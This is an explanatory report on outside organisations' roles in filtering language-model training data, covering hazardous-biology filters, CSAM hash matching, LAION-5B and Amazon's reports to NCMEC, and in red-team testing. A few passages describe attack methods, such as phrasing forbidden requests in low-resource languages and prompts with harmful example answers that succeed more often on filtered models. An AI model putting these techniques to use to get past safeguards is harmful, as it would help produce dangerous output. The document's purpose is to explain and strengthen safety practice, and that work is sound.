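# Outside organisations in the filtering of training data and the red-team testing of language models

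## Filtering, red-team testing and the outside organisations involved

A language model is a program that produces text after learning, from a very large body of writing, which words tend to follow which. Some of the data developers collect for training is harmful. It may include technical detail relevant to biological weapons or, where developers also collect images, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to hold in most countries. Before training, developers filter the data to remove documents the model should not learn from. After training, they have people try to get harmful output from the model, which is called red-team testing. Outside organisations take part in both stages, including child-protection bodies, universities, government institutes and specialist testing firms. How much their involvement proves depends on which part of the work they took part in and what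 they were able to see.

### How a language model is made

The developer begins by collecting pretraining data, the text from which the model will first learn. Most of it comes from the web, and outsiders may already be involved, because many developers start from a collection that someone else has published. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did so in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), to find out whether leaving hazardous biology out of the training data would keep a model from learning about it. They work at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models openly; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and the University of Oxford. Collections like the one they used hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read.

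So the developer filters by machine. Outside organisations become substantially involved at this stage, supplying detection tools, lists of known bad material, labelled examples and advice on what counts as harmful.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the data, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. Outside organisations seldom take part. Pretraining often has more than one phase. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion more in an "annealing" phase, which had a larger share of instructional and specialist material. They filtered the data for both phases. If only the first were filtered, unwanted material could still enter through the second, where specialist text is concentrated.

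In post-training, the developer trains the model on a smaller, selected set of examples to make it follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. People, often employees of an outside vendor, write and rate many of these examples.

The developer then runs its own evaluations and may give outside testers early access to the model. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has supported outside tests of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the company decides on release. Most fixes change post-training or the software around the model. A better data filter helps only if the developer pretrains a model from scratch, which is expensive, so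 developers rarely go back to the data after a bad result at this stage.

At release, the developer either keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still screen requests and answers, or publishes the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Either way, people with no tie to the company can now start testing the model.

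### The working vocabulary

A filter is the whole procedure for deciding which documents to remove from the training data. A biology filter might remove a paper on making a virus spread more easily and keep one on how vaccines work.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files. If a photograph from the web has the same fingerprint as an image that police seized years ago, the developer can remove it without anyone looking at it. The method finds only known files, so it misses new images, whose fingerprints are not on the list.

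A blocklist is a list of words or phrases used to select documents for removal or closer inspection. O'Brien and colleagues pulled out any document that contained two or more terms from a list that included "pathogen". Over 90 per cent of documents passed without further review, and looking up words takes almost no computation. But a blocklist is crude and can catch harmless documents, since a hospital hygiene leaflet may well contain two of the terms. A classifier, which is a model that scores how likely a document is to belong to a given category, can help correct such errors. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues ran a classifier over the documents that the blocklist had caught and put back those with low scores.

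Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Suppose a collection contains 100 documents on hazardous biology, and a filter removes 300 documents, 90 of them hazardous. Its recall, the share of the target documents that it caught, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of removed documents that really were targets, is 30 per cent. Developers can usually buy one with the other, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than miss things. (The example cheats a little, because it assumes that somebody knows there were 100 hazardous documents to begin with.)

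Red-team testing takes its name from security work, where a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker. For language models, it means deliberately trying to draw out harmful output or a dangerous ability. A tester might put a forbidden request in a language for which the model had little training text. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) records that outside researchers found this weakness in released models. Usage of the term varies. OpenAI reserves it for stress-testing safeguards and has other names for work that measures what a model can do, so anyone commissioning a "red team" should ask which of these the contract covers.

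### Five things an outsider can do

The supplier of a detection tool or list provides material that the developer cannot easily assemble. CSAM is the clearest example, because a company that is not legally allowed to hold the images can hardly compile their fingerprints. In biology, the obstacle is the effort and specialist knowledge required more than the law. O'Brien and colleagues derived their blocklist from 24,453 documents that another research group had gathered alongside WMDP, a set of exam questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. That group shares the documents only with people who register. A supplier never needs to see the training data, because the developer applies the list in-house.

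Labellers, which can be people or language models, sort large numbers of examples for a classifier to learn from, and the classifier repeats their mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 documents for their classifier. Experts had labelled the biology texts, both hazardous and ordinary, and a language model had labelled the general ones. When labellers are people, the public usually cannot find out what they were told to do. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave OpenAI zero for disclosing its instructions to the people who produce its data, and zero for information on their pay, location and protections.

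Subject experts decide what is harmful, because software engineers cannot be expected to know which step in a laboratory protocol is the hard one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that companies may lack both data and expertise in highly specialised or classified areas. The experts' choices limit every later step. Subject experts built the biology part of WMDP around six topics, and a filter derived from it cannot be relied on to catch dangers outside them. Experts also take part later, when models are tested. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice.

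Outside testers bring methods that the developer did not think of, and they have no stake in the design. There is evidence that this works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. But some outside testers only add expertise or capacity to the developer's internal assessment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes them from assessors who apply their own methods to a safety claim, and describes them as less concerned with evaluating claims. A company's report may list both kinds under the same heading.

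The auditor checks what the developer says about itself, providing credibility that the developer cannot produce in-house. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit in their sense does both, with deep and secure access to non-public information. That access could in principle extend to the filter, because Brundage and colleagues list training processes among the things an auditor should see. Present practice is well short of that. On their scale of four assurance levels, the best current work reaches only the lowest, at which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A methodology review is more limited than an audit.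 Outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests without running them again, as they did for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

### First, second and third parties

Nearly all of this work is called "third-party", but the term also has a stricter meaning. In *FLARE-AI*, a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rank evaluations by independence. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation by someone the developer has contracted, and third-party evaluation by someone independent of the developer. They credit this scale to the 2024 paper on safe harbours, which had warned of conflicts of interest where companies choose their own evaluators.

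*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party much more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition includes people who work in another department of the same company.

Most of the firms that developers call third parties are second parties by the stricter test. In a survey published as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI was asked which organisations had carried out commissioned external tests. It named three specialist testing groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as "independent third party labs". In its own account of external testing from the same year, OpenAI says that it offers payment to all such assessors, though some decline, and the contract extracts it published call the assessor "Supplier". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write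 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. These sources describe how the best-known arrangements work, but they don't cover every testing firm.

Some organisations do not fit neatly into these categories. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing involved, and its work on unreleased models depends on their goodwill. That puts it somewhere between a second and a third party. Researchers who test released models independently are clearly third parties, but their work begins only after release. Legislation may create more third parties. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large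 developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, although an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would still closely resemble a contractor.

"Second party" means that the developer had a say in who looked, what they looked at, and for how long. The term is not a criticism, since a contract is often the only way to get access to a model before release, and the work done under it can be excellent.

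### What a supplier and a red team are unable to check

Outside involvement in filtering does not by itself assure that the filter works, because the supplier of a blocklist or the expert who wrote a definition may have finished contributing before the filter runs. A developer could use an excellent blocklist but set the classifier's threshold so high that half the hazardous text gets through, and forget to filter the annealing data. It could still truthfully say that leading experts had helped, and those experts would have no way of noticing the failures.

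*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar gap in model testing. For a joint international exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give anyone authority over its design, execution or resources. Their cases concern testing, so applying this conclusion to data filtering is an analogy, but outside contributors to filtering are in much the same position.

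An outside organisation may also have to assess work it contributed to. Staff of UK AISI helped to build the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, and UK AISI tests companies' models before release. If a company adopted that filter, the institute could still test the resulting model competently, but it would not be a fully independent judge of whether the filter's definition of hazardous biology had been too narrow.

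Red teams have the opposite limitation, because they come in at the end and see the model but not the data. The access OpenAI lists for outside assessors includes early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some, the model's written reasoning, but not training data. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes these evaluations as work on models. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised "embedded" evaluators with privileges like those of employees. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the commitment, even these evaluators are there to get access to models before deployment.

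When a tester asks a model for a dangerous protocol and gets nothing useful, that result alone doesn't show that data filtering worked. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sorts the safeguards for open-weight models into those that restrict access to an ability the model has, those that remove the ability after pretraining, and those that stop it from forming by filtering the data. Any of these could explain the result, as could a model too weak to answer or a badly worded question. Testing a version of the model without refusals rules out refusal as the cause, but not the other explanations.

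A dangerous answer is just as hard to trace to its cause. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked the hazardous knowledge, could still use it when someone supplied it in the prompt. A tester who gave such a model a search tool might therefore get dangerous answers even if the filter had removed the hazardous material from the training data.

The clearest way to measure a filter's effect is to compare the filtered model with one that differs only in having been trained without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because they trained both. Outside such experiments, the unfiltered model rarely exists. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and other researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes.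 *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out that how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter remains unknown. Nobody can therefore say how much the filter had reduced those abilities.

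## Screening training data for child sexual abuse material

Developers can't begin screening for CSAM by examining the material and deciding what to exclude, as they can with papers on hazardous biology. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied online abuse, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people who build datasets are not allowed to search for such images and must report any they find. The reference lists therefore come from organisations that are permitted to look.

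### The lists and their holders

The main American hash list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to take in reports of child sexual abuse. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Companies use the list voluntarily, but federal law requires US companies to tell NCMEC's CyberTipline when they become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their systems. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) keep their own lists. Thorn, an American nonprofit, makes software for matching files against such lists, and a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued yet.

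This screening is relevant to language models because many of them now take images as well as text, and developers gather pictures from the web to train them. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) records that Claude did not generate images in May 2025, but that some of the images in its training data came from web crawls. A model that cannot generate images will not produce new abuse images, but its developer may still be holding illegal files, and every further copy keeps pictures of a real child's abuse in circulation.

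Image hashes cannot detect written material, such as stories that sexualise children or advice on grooming them. A text classifier can score such passages, and it can also provide an additional check on an image by scoring the text around it. Developers have published little about using text classifiers on training data. Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as a check on users' prompts and the model's replies.

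### From matching to reporting

Once a developer has an agreement with a list holder, the simplest check is exact matching, which uses a hash that depends on every byte of the file. Exact matching produces very few false alarms, but it misses every altered copy, because cropping a picture or saving it again changes the hash completely.

Perceptual matching is meant to catch altered copies. Software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a hash from what a picture looks like, so a resized version gets nearly the same hash as the original. Somebody has to set the matching threshold, which is how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, the developer catches more cropped or recoloured copies but also flags more innocent pictures that resemble something on the list.

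Developers need a classifier to detect abuse images that are not on any list. When Thiel examined LAION-5B, a very large public collection of links to web images, he used Thorn's classifier to score images that PhotoDNA had not flagged. He sent the highest-scoring links to C3P, whose staff may lawfully open them to check. Ordinary adult-content filters are a poor substitute. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year of a voluntary scheme for AI companies, warns that such filters may miss signals specific to abuse material, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where a picture was taken.

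An image generator can still learn to produce CSAM from a dataset that passes all these checks. Generators combine concepts, so one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to put the two together. A case study by Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), attributes the uniquely high risk of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image generator, to this mixture and to actual CSAM in its training data. The remedy is not to train the same model on both kinds of picture.

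Screening is difficult because software has to recognise both sexual content and children. Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios, told Thorn that its detector for sexual content is about 95 per cent accurate and that its tools for estimating age are less accurate. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, found that leaving children out of the training data altogether gives limited protection and that people can get round it. The problem is most obvious in models that generate pictures, but Thorn wants companies to deal with it in text models too.

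After finding a match, the developer removes the file, reports it and records where it came from. This record is easy to neglect because it doesn't improve the model, but it may be the most useful part of the report for a child-protection body. If the record includes a web address, NCMEC can ask the host to take the picture down. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average.

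### LAION-5B and its cleaned successor

LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets for AI research, built LAION-5B from a general crawl of the web. The dataset contained about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions and a few computed scores, but not the images. Developers who trained on it, including those of Stable Diffusion, downloaded the images from the links. LAION had already filtered the dataset with what it called its own "rigorous filters", one of which used a model to compare each image with a list of unwanted keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were sensible and others were not. "Underaged", for instance, is a legal concept that an image model has hardly learned.

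Somebody outside LAION noticed troubling content, could not get anyone to act, and took the matter to Stanford. Thiel started work in about September 2023. He selected the links most likely to lead to CSAM, partly using LAION's own scores for unsafe content, and submitted the addresses to PhotoDNA, so his team never downloaded the pictures for that check. C3P reviewed the matches and identified the false ones. Thiel then searched the dataset for entries whose numerical representations resembled those of confirmed images, and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan.

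Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He had found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outsiders had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The true number was higher, because about 30 per cent of the links were dead by the time he checked them, and people who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on pictures he could not test. He guessed that it was two to five times what he had found. He also told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

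LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It could check the links without opening any of them because it had computed exact hashes for the images in early 2023, originally to stop anyone from inserting altered images into the dataset. LAION (2024) describes comparing these with hashes from three suppliers.

| Supplier | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
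|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

After accounting for overlap, LAION removed 2,236 links. The differences between the rows show that a check against only one list can miss most of the links. If LAION had obtained only the IWF's list, it would have found 18 links and might have thought the dataset was nearly clean.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because, it says, many of the links are probably dead. That is fair for images its partners knew of in July 2024, but not for all the abuse material in the dataset, because exact matching would have missed resized copies of listed images and any image the partners had never seen. LAION also used the result to dismiss claims of many thousands of links, which this method cannot justify. The partners supplied the lists, but the account of the check is LAION's own.

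As Thiel had foreseen, publishing the cleaned dataset lets anyone compare it with the old version and see what was removed. A list of just the 2,236 removed links would be a directory of abuse images, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, selected by keywords and by their scores for unsafe content, to hide the few dangerous links among harmless ones. Researchers who still hold the old dataset can use the difference between the versions to clean their copies.

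The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) later found abusive images in data used to train the filters themselves. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, to train software for detecting nudity. In October 2025, C3P announced that it had found nearly 680 images in the collection that it knows or suspects to be abusive or exploitative material involving minors. It searched only for material it already knew, so the real number may be higher. More than 120 of the images showed victims whom the authorities had identified or who were otherwise known, according to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P counted over 250 academic works that cited the dataset, or used it or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier.

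### Amazon's million reports

In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries sent NCMEC 64,195 reports of suspected CSAM. In 2025, the company sent hundreds of thousands from its AI training data alone. A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, uncovered the source of the increase in January 2026. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and that most of them came from Amazon.

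Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, called Amazon's reports "inactionable". They contained almost nothing about where the material had come from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could not have it taken down or help the police find anyone. Amazon replied that it lacked the information needed for an actionable report because of how it sourced the data. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC later told Congress that an Amazon representative had said the company intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user.

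Amazon also told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. People later reviewed the matches. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says that it reported 1,098,047 items from its training data, confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671. The scan's precision was therefore about 0.4 per cent, or one real case in every 250 reports.

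The looser threshold was defensible for deciding what to remove. Amazon had scanned billions of items, and losing a million harmless ones makes little difference to a training set of that size, while missing an abuse image is a serious failure. The benefit is harder to judge because Amazon does not say how many of the 4,376 a stricter threshold would have missed. The mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting, since a wrong report takes up the time of people who are looking for children in danger.

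A developer can avoid this by removing everything that matches loosely and reporting only what a human reviewer has confirmed. Amazon already did this in its photo-storage service, where reviewers verify the matches found by Thorn's software, but it did not use that software on its training data. Amazon (2026) told Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that by April 2026 it had given NCMEC web addresses for confirmed items where these were available, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. In August NCMEC reported that Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it files a report, and that it includes source addresses and the files themselves, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

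Meanwhile the totals had misled the public. The CyberTipline form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies tick it whether they are reporting a picture made by a model, a user's attempt to make one, or an old photograph found in training data. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and said none involved AI-generated material. On the day Bloomberg's article appeared, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn published an open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, pointing out that at least 78 per cent of the reports had nothing to do with AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the *Times* had run a correction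 a day after its story, but only to say that the figure included attempts to create such images.

Pfefferkorn then made a second error in her letter by treating all 380,000 reports as known CSAM, because Amazon had described the scan as a comparison with a database of known material. She added a note about false positives the next day, and Amazon's count later showed that nearly all its training-data reports for the year had been wrong. She asked NCMEC to split the box into clearer categories. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its reporting system, but that the usefulness of a better form would still depend on what companies chose to enter.

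NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a breakdown published since Bloomberg's account, lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data for 2025, not counting Amazon's. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Bloomberg account, in which an NCMEC official said that other large companies had together made "a handful" of such reports. The two statements may count different companies, but neither source explains the difference.

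### Promises and progress reports

In April 2024, Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human obtained commitments called Safety by Design from AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promised to detect and remove CSAM from their training data, report confirmed material, address the risk of mixing children's images with adult sexual content, and publish their progress. Thorn collects the results, and *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is the first annual report covering all the companies.

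Portnoff and Simpson state that Thorn, the child-protection charity named on the report's cover, did not independently confirm, investigate or audit the information companies provided, so the report does not confirm that they did what they describe. Companies filled in a survey or supplied a link to something they had already published. In its one-sentence entry on training data, OpenAI says that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data. Google gives more detail, including its use of hash matching and child-safety classifiers, and says that it found and reported CSAM in its training data in 2025.

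In its entry, Meta reports that it filters all its datasets except those that humans have fully reviewed and those from platforms with evidence of standard protections. When judging a platform, Meta considers, among other things, whether the platform publicly says that it screens for CSAM. Thorn is therefore repeating an unverified statement from Meta that may itself rely on a platform's statement.

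Mistral AI, a French developer, reported that it had audited 100 per cent of its datasets for CSAM and other sexual exploitation of children. Portnoff and Simpson add in a footnote that the figure refers to filtering for adult content in general, and that such a filter may miss characteristics specific to CSAM. An informed publisher can add a useful note like this without an audit, but Thorn could spot the problem only because Mistral had described its method. For some companies the report also lists promises not yet kept. Thorn identifies these by comparing each promise with the company's own description of its work, so "no gap" means only that the two match.

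Amazon chose to supply a link to its transparency report for 2024. By the time Thorn published its annual report in October 2025, Amazon had already sent NCMEC several hundred thousand reports. Most were false, but Thorn's procedure would not have revealed this. In the accompanying review of the year, Thorn listed hundreds of thousands of reports to the CyberTipline among the companies' achievements, without saying which companies had filed them. Judged by the number of reports, Amazon would have appeared very successful in 2025.

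Thorn itself argues for independent evaluation, because outsiders notice what internal teams miss. Testing the finished model also cannot easily make up for weak screening, because US law, as Meta points out, forbids attempts to create CSAM even as a test. Thorn (2025) and UK AISI have written a safety protocol that covers model training as well as later stages, and Thorn expects technical standards of this kind to make third-party audits possible.

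Anthropic's own statement is more informative than most because it describes unfinished work. In May 2025, a year after making the commitments, the company was matching users' uploads against known CSAM and had reported 859 images. For training data, it was still "actively working to set up" hash matching and reporting with third parties, and had begun to apply a general adult-content filter to images from web crawls. By January 2026 it had told Bloomberg that it searches its training data for CSAM and had not reported any from it. The data may have contained none, or the search may have covered only exact copies of listed images or only part of the data. Anthropic has not published the lists, thresholds or coverage figures that an outsider would need to determine which.

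## Filtering dangerous technical knowledge with outside experts

An abuse image on NCMEC's list is illegal wherever it turns up, so a developer who finds a match doesn't have to decide whether to remove it. No one keeps a similar list of forbidden documents on biology, chemistry or nuclear physics. A paper on how a virus enters human cells helps people design vaccines, but it might also help someone make the virus more dangerous. The same facts can also appear in different words in a journal article, a lecture transcript and an exam question, and no fingerprint would connect them.

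The developer therefore has to say what it wants to keep out and then build a procedure that recognises it. An outside expert can inform every decision involved, but the choice of how much useful knowledge to give up for safety is the developer's to make. *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes their biology filter in enough detail for a reader to follow each decision.

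### The threat model and the written definition

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm with a language model's help, and what those people lack. A developer may worry about a novice who has never worked in a laboratory, or about a trained biologist missing one specialised step. These call for different filters, because ordinary teaching material could help the novice, but the biologist already knows it. An expert can identify which steps stop people and which alarming facts are in standard textbooks. The developer has to decide which of these people it is trying to stop, and how much legitimate use it will give up to do so.

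A developer also has to decide whether it wants to remove knowledge or change behaviour, since filtering seems to work much better for knowledge. In earlier projects, other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from one of these projects, and the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. They speculate that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because these come from a small set of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to go along with a bad request doesn't depend on any particular document and so would be harder to filter out.

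The written definition turns the threat model into instructions that a labeller can apply. It should list the topics, specify how much detail makes a text hazardous, and give exceptions. Experts can draft the list and supply borderline examples of both hazardous and acceptable text. Because much of the relevant nuclear expertise is secret, a nuclear specialist may be able to say that a topic belongs on the list but not why, and the developer then has to accept a rule it cannot check. The developer decides the exceptions, and might, for example, keep histories of weapons programmes but remove technical reports from the same programmes.

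O'Brien and colleagues used the subject matter of WMDP, the exam described earlier, to define what is too dangerous to keep. They acknowledge that they did not address where the line should lie in real use. WMDP covers facts related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. This let them publish much more than a company working with dangerous knowledge itself could, but their results are about a proxy for that knowledge.

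Even so, they blacked out the hazard criteria in their published labelling instructions and did not release the documents they had filtered out. A precise account of which knowledge is dangerous is useful to someone who wants to misuse it. An outside reviewer who wants to judge how a filter defines dangerous knowledge will usually have to get the definition from the developer in confidence.

### Labelled examples and the people who label them

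Harmless examples are as important as hazardous ones in training a classifier. If a developer used virology papers as the hazardous examples and cookery pages as the harmless ones, the classifier would learn to recognise biology rather than hazardous biology. The biology collection from WMDP avoids this problem by pairing the papers on its target topics with 66,360 on general biology. Choosing such pairs is probably the most valuable contribution a subject expert can make to a filter, because the hard cases are ordinary papers that look hazardous to an outsider.

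These examples were all scientific papers, but most web text is not, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, label about 75,000 web documents that their blocklist had caught. The classifier's final training set contained 67,517 examples of hazardous text, of which 15,231 were papers that the experts had chosen. The rest were machine rewrites of those papers or web documents that Llama had labelled. When a developer says that experts labelled its training examples, the experts may have seen only some of them.

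The developer chooses the labellers, their workload and their working conditions. An early OpenAI contract shows how badly this can go. In November 2021, the company began sending text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. It wanted labelled examples of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to build a detector for toxic text. OpenAI later confirmed that the work contributed to a tool built into ChatGPT and to efforts to remove toxic material from training data. OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, revealed the details.

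Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. He found three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, under which around three dozen people read and labelled the passages. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Three of the four workers said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages were more than 1,000 words long. The passages included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. All four said the work had scarred them mentally, and that counselling sessions were rare and did not help.

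Sama disputed much of this. It told Perrigo that the quota was 70 passages a shift, that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. It said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors' pay. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health provision, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty.

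The relationship ended over a separate pilot project in February 2022, in which Sama collected images for OpenAI. According to a billing document, Sama delivered 1,400 images, some in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Employees told Perrigo that their managers had instead attributed the cancellation to a damaging report TIME had just published on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs.

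The two companies gave different accounts of which images OpenAI had asked for. Before work begins, a contract can specify the kinds of material it covers, the daily quota, access to counselling and the right to refuse. Labelling virology papers is unlikely to harm anyone in the same way. But developers who filter out dangerous knowledge often need other filters too, and people may still have to read the material those are meant to catch.

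### The blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues again used Llama to build their blocklist, though an expert could write one by hand. They had the model extract technical terms from the 15,231 hazardous papers in their training set and then judge whether each was relevant to biological risk. To exclude terms too common in general biology, they kept only those with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in hazardous papers. This left 6,178 terms. Their published random sample of 100 includes many virus names, but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A biologist would probably have questioned both, and an outside expert could reasonably read through the whole list.

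The developer decides how many blocklisted terms a document may contain before the filter acts, and what the filter then does. With a limit of two, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, about 34 million. On test documents that already had labels, its recall was 98 per cent. Its precision was 58 per cent without the web documents that Llama had labelled and 44 per cent with them, so more than half of what it caught in the second test was harmless by the team's own labels.

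The filter may be less accurate on real training data than those figures indicate. More than a third of the documents in the larger test set were hazardous, which is surely a far higher share than on the web, and precision tends to fall as hazardous documents become rarer. The recall figure also applies to the web only if hazardous text there uses the vocabulary of the papers from which the blocklist came. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the real training data, because that would have required labelling a large sample of it.

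### The classifier and its threshold

The second stage uses a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that is suited to sorting text and needs little compute. It reads a long document in pieces and gives each piece a score between 0 and 1. If any piece scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document, so one dangerous paragraph is enough to remove a long review article. This improves recall but also discards the rest of the article.

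Running a classifier over millions of documents takes little computation compared with training a model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors. O'Brien and colleagues calculated that the most demanding version of the filter, including running Llama and training the classifier, added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train one model. Their computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000. By comparison, WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams, which O'Brien and colleagues could use without paying for the work again. A developer that has to commission its own expert material may find that the experts cost much more than the filtering.

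The choice of threshold greatly affects how much text is removed. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105, so the filter removed a document if the classifier scored any part of it at just over 1 per cent or higher. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, where the two stages together removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. At that setting, the classifier put back about eight of every nine documents that the blocklist had caught. Either the blocklist was catching a lot of harmless text or the classifier at 0.5 was letting hazardous text through, and probably both.

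An expert can read documents that score just above and just below a proposed threshold, and tell the developer what useful material the filter would remove and what dangerous material it would let through. These descriptions are a better basis for the decision than the threshold number, which has no meaning outside the classifier that produced it. But the expert can't say how much medical knowledge is worth losing for a given reduction in risk. The developer has to decide that, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for the decision in writing.

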